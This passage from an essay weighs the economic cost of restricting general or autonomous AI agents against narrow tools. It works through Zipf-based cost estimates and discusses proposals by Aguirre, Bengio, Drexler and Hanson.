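Gwern adds that the ability to act makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and when to use other software. Similarly, researchers who can stop a medical trial as soon as the answer is clear often need far fewer patients than those who fix the number in advance. An agent can also just answer questions, so in principle it should never do worse than a tool.

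That last step assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and rare work may not provide it. Gwern's economic examples are mostly frequent and easy to score, such as trades, chess moves and driving routes. An office that handles one patent estate a year can't build up the record needed to justify letting the agent work unsupervised. Gwern lists "idiosyncratic situations" among the things that may slow the adoption of agents, along with regulation and fear of rare disasters.

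Drexler thinks people will hand over fast tactical decisions to AI but keep strategic ones, where quality matters more than speed and they can judge the AI's advice before acting on it. Ngo replies that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on that advice. If Ngo is right, human involvement will last longest where people can still add something. The clerk's knowledge of who agreed what with the professor may be a good example.

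AI systems may also become more autonomous even if offices have little demand for it. *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that AI companies make their systems more agentic because it makes business sense, and that training a system to be more effective tends to make it more agentic anyway.

### Breadth, autonomy and the number of suppliers

These writers often discuss three pressures together that have different causes.

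| Pressure toward | Main cause | What rare tasks add |
|---|---|---|
| Broad models | Developers can share training costs across many tasks | A lot, since few rare jobs could pay for their own system |
| Autonomous action | People are slow and expensive | Some, since there are more hand-offs to save, but too few past results to justify skipping the checks |
| Few suppliers | Training a leading model costs a great deal | Little, since this depends on the total cost of training and the size of the whole market |

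Autonomy, generality and market concentration can each occur without the others. Waymo's car, for example, is autonomous but narrow. Several companies compete to sell general models, and a single vendor could dominate the market for a suite of narrow tools. Hanson's evidence is about the size of firms, so it bears more on the number of suppliers than on the breadth of any one model.

The costs of covering rare tasks mainly affect how broad an AI needs to be, and breadth is not Drexler's main worry. An agent that settles the professor's estate and stops when the heirs have their money fits Shah's definition of a service, even if the same model designs logos the next day. A market of general agents could therefore keep much of the safety Drexler wanted, if each job has an end, a budget and limited access to other systems. The risk would return if a university told an agent to look for odd jobs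 indefinitely and do whatever seemed useful.

### What a restriction would give up

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) wants governments to prevent AI that is at once highly autonomous, highly general and at least as intelligent as the most capable people. His main measures are caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, strict legal liability for developers of systems that combine the three properties, and safety requirements that rise with the risk. Systems with only one or two of the properties would remain legal, with more care for those that have two. Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI" proposal concentrates on autonomy and describes a system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.

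Neither proposal bans broad models, which matters a great deal for the cost. A stricter rule that allowed only specialized tools would give up three things:

- **Rare tasks.** People would go back to doing the jobs that no specialized tool could pay for.
- **Hand-offs.** A person would have to carry work from one tool to the next, or programmers would have to connect the tools.
- **Set-up savings.** An office would have to connect every tool to its records separately, instead of connecting one agent once.

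The three-way cost comparison gives a rough estimate of the loss on rare tasks. The estimate uses the same ten million instances a year and the same costs, with F as the tool's yearly fixed cost. A task that comes up n times a year costs 30n with a person and F + n with a tool. The loss from not using the agent is the amount by which the lower of these exceeds the agent's cost, 200 + 12n, or zero if it doesn't.

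For a task that comes up 1,000 times a year, a person costs $30,000 and the agent $12,200. If F is $60,000, banning the agent sends the work back to a person and loses $17,800. If F is $3,000, a tool does the work for $4,000 and the ban costs nothing. Adding up the losses over all task types gives these yearly totals:

| Zipf exponent | Loss if a tool costs $60,000 a year | Loss if a tool costs $3,000 a year |
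|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (heavier tail) | $120 million | $57 million |
| 1.0 | $69 million | $25 million |
| 1.2 (lighter tail) | $32 million | $9 million |

The loss therefore ranges from 3 to 40 percent of the $300 million it would cost for people to do all this work. It depends heavily on the cost of tools and on how much of the work consists of rare tasks, a share nobody has measured for the whole economy.

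With an exponent of 1, cheap tools could make up for nearly all of what the ban takes away. All the work would cost about $95 million with $3,000 tools and no agents, and $97 million with $60,000 tools and agents. But the $3,000 figure assumes that coding agents write and repair the tools. The ban would have to exempt those agents, as Drexler's service for developing services requires, and a system that can write and run any program is hard to keep narrow.

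The table also leaves out the hand-offs and the shared connection, and counting them would make the loss larger. But the table is based on the assumption that the agent's work is good enough to use, and the loss from a ban is smaller where it isn't.

Banning only autonomy would cost less than banning general agents. Suppose a general model may only advise, so a clerk must carry out each step. If this adds 16 minutes, the cost per use rises from $12 to $20. With an exponent of 1 and $60,000 tools, the yearly loss is $37 million, compared with $69 million under a ban on general agents. The office would keep almost half of the agent's savings because it could still use one broad model for many kinds of work.

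### The case that the loss is small

Aguirre thinks "we may lose surprisingly little" by keeping AI narrow. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay, he points out that some of the most capable AI is already narrow, including systems that recognize speech, generate images and make scientific predictions. He argues that physics doesn't need an artificial physicist because it has human ones who could do more with better tools. He adds that developers could combine components into larger systems that people can monitor and understand, and that society has barely begun to use the AI it already has.

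The break-even formula supports his point about science, because the value of each use can be enormous for an important discovery. If a $60,000 model saves a laboratory $100,000 on one experiment, it pays for itself in a single use. A specialized tool can therefore be worth building for rare work, as long as each instance is valuable enough. The professor's royalties are a poor candidate because that work is both rare and cheap to do by hand.

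But scientific work also includes many rare and varied tasks. A tool like AlphaFold wouldn't help Patel's biologist recognize immune cells on her own laboratory's slides. Human checks also take time. Hanson quotes the blogger Peter McCluskey, who guessed that breaking cancer research into subtasks for people to approve might delay cures by hours or months. McCluskey couldn't think of a realistic case where the delay would create a strong incentive to use a general agent, but he found this one close enough to be "unsettling".

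Aguirre accepts that cures would come later and calls this "a real cost". In March 2025, he judged that tools comparable to the leading systems of the time were probably manageable. The best score on the *Remote Labor Index* has since risen from 2.5 to 41.3 percent. Holding AI at its early 2025 level would therefore mean giving up far more today than it would have then, and the loss grows with each new release.

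Aguirre's strongest argument is that a decision to wait can be reversed, unlike a catastrophe. If general agents have benefits that tools can't provide, people can still get those benefits later, once someone has shown how to build the agents safely. A rough calculation shows what cost is acceptable. Aguirre puts the world's yearly output at $100 trillion, so a restriction that costs 1 percent of it costs $1 trillion a year. If a catastrophe would destroy 30 years of output, or $3,000 trillion, the restriction is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by at least 1 in 3,000. If the restriction cost 10 percent of output, it would have to lower that chance by at least 1 in 300.

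Counting the lives lost would lower the level of risk needed to justify a restriction, while giving less weight to future output would raise it. Estimates of the risk from advanced AI differ by much more than a factor of ten, so for many people, how much rare tasks matter would not change whether a restriction is justified.

Firms would have a stronger incentive to break a ban on general agents if narrow tools were expensive. In the example with $60,000 tools and an exponent of 1, breaking the ban would cut an organization's costs from $166 million to $97 million, or by 41 percent. With $3,000 tools, it would cut them by 26 percent. Anyone who wants AI to stay narrow therefore has a reason to make narrow tools cheap to build and connect.

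Regulation can also easily favor broad systems. Hanson lists the fixed cost of complying with rules among the things that favor large technology firms, and the same cost would favor broad systems if it applied to each tool. Suppose every specialized tool needed a safety approval that cost $10,000 a year. A $3,000 tool would then need about 450 uses a year to be cheaper than a person, up from about 100. Aguirre's plan partly avoids this, since it sets lighter requirements for specialized systems and shields developers of limited ones from strict liability. Regulators could also approve similar tools as a family, so that a Swiss pension module wouldn't need its own approval once the French one had passed.
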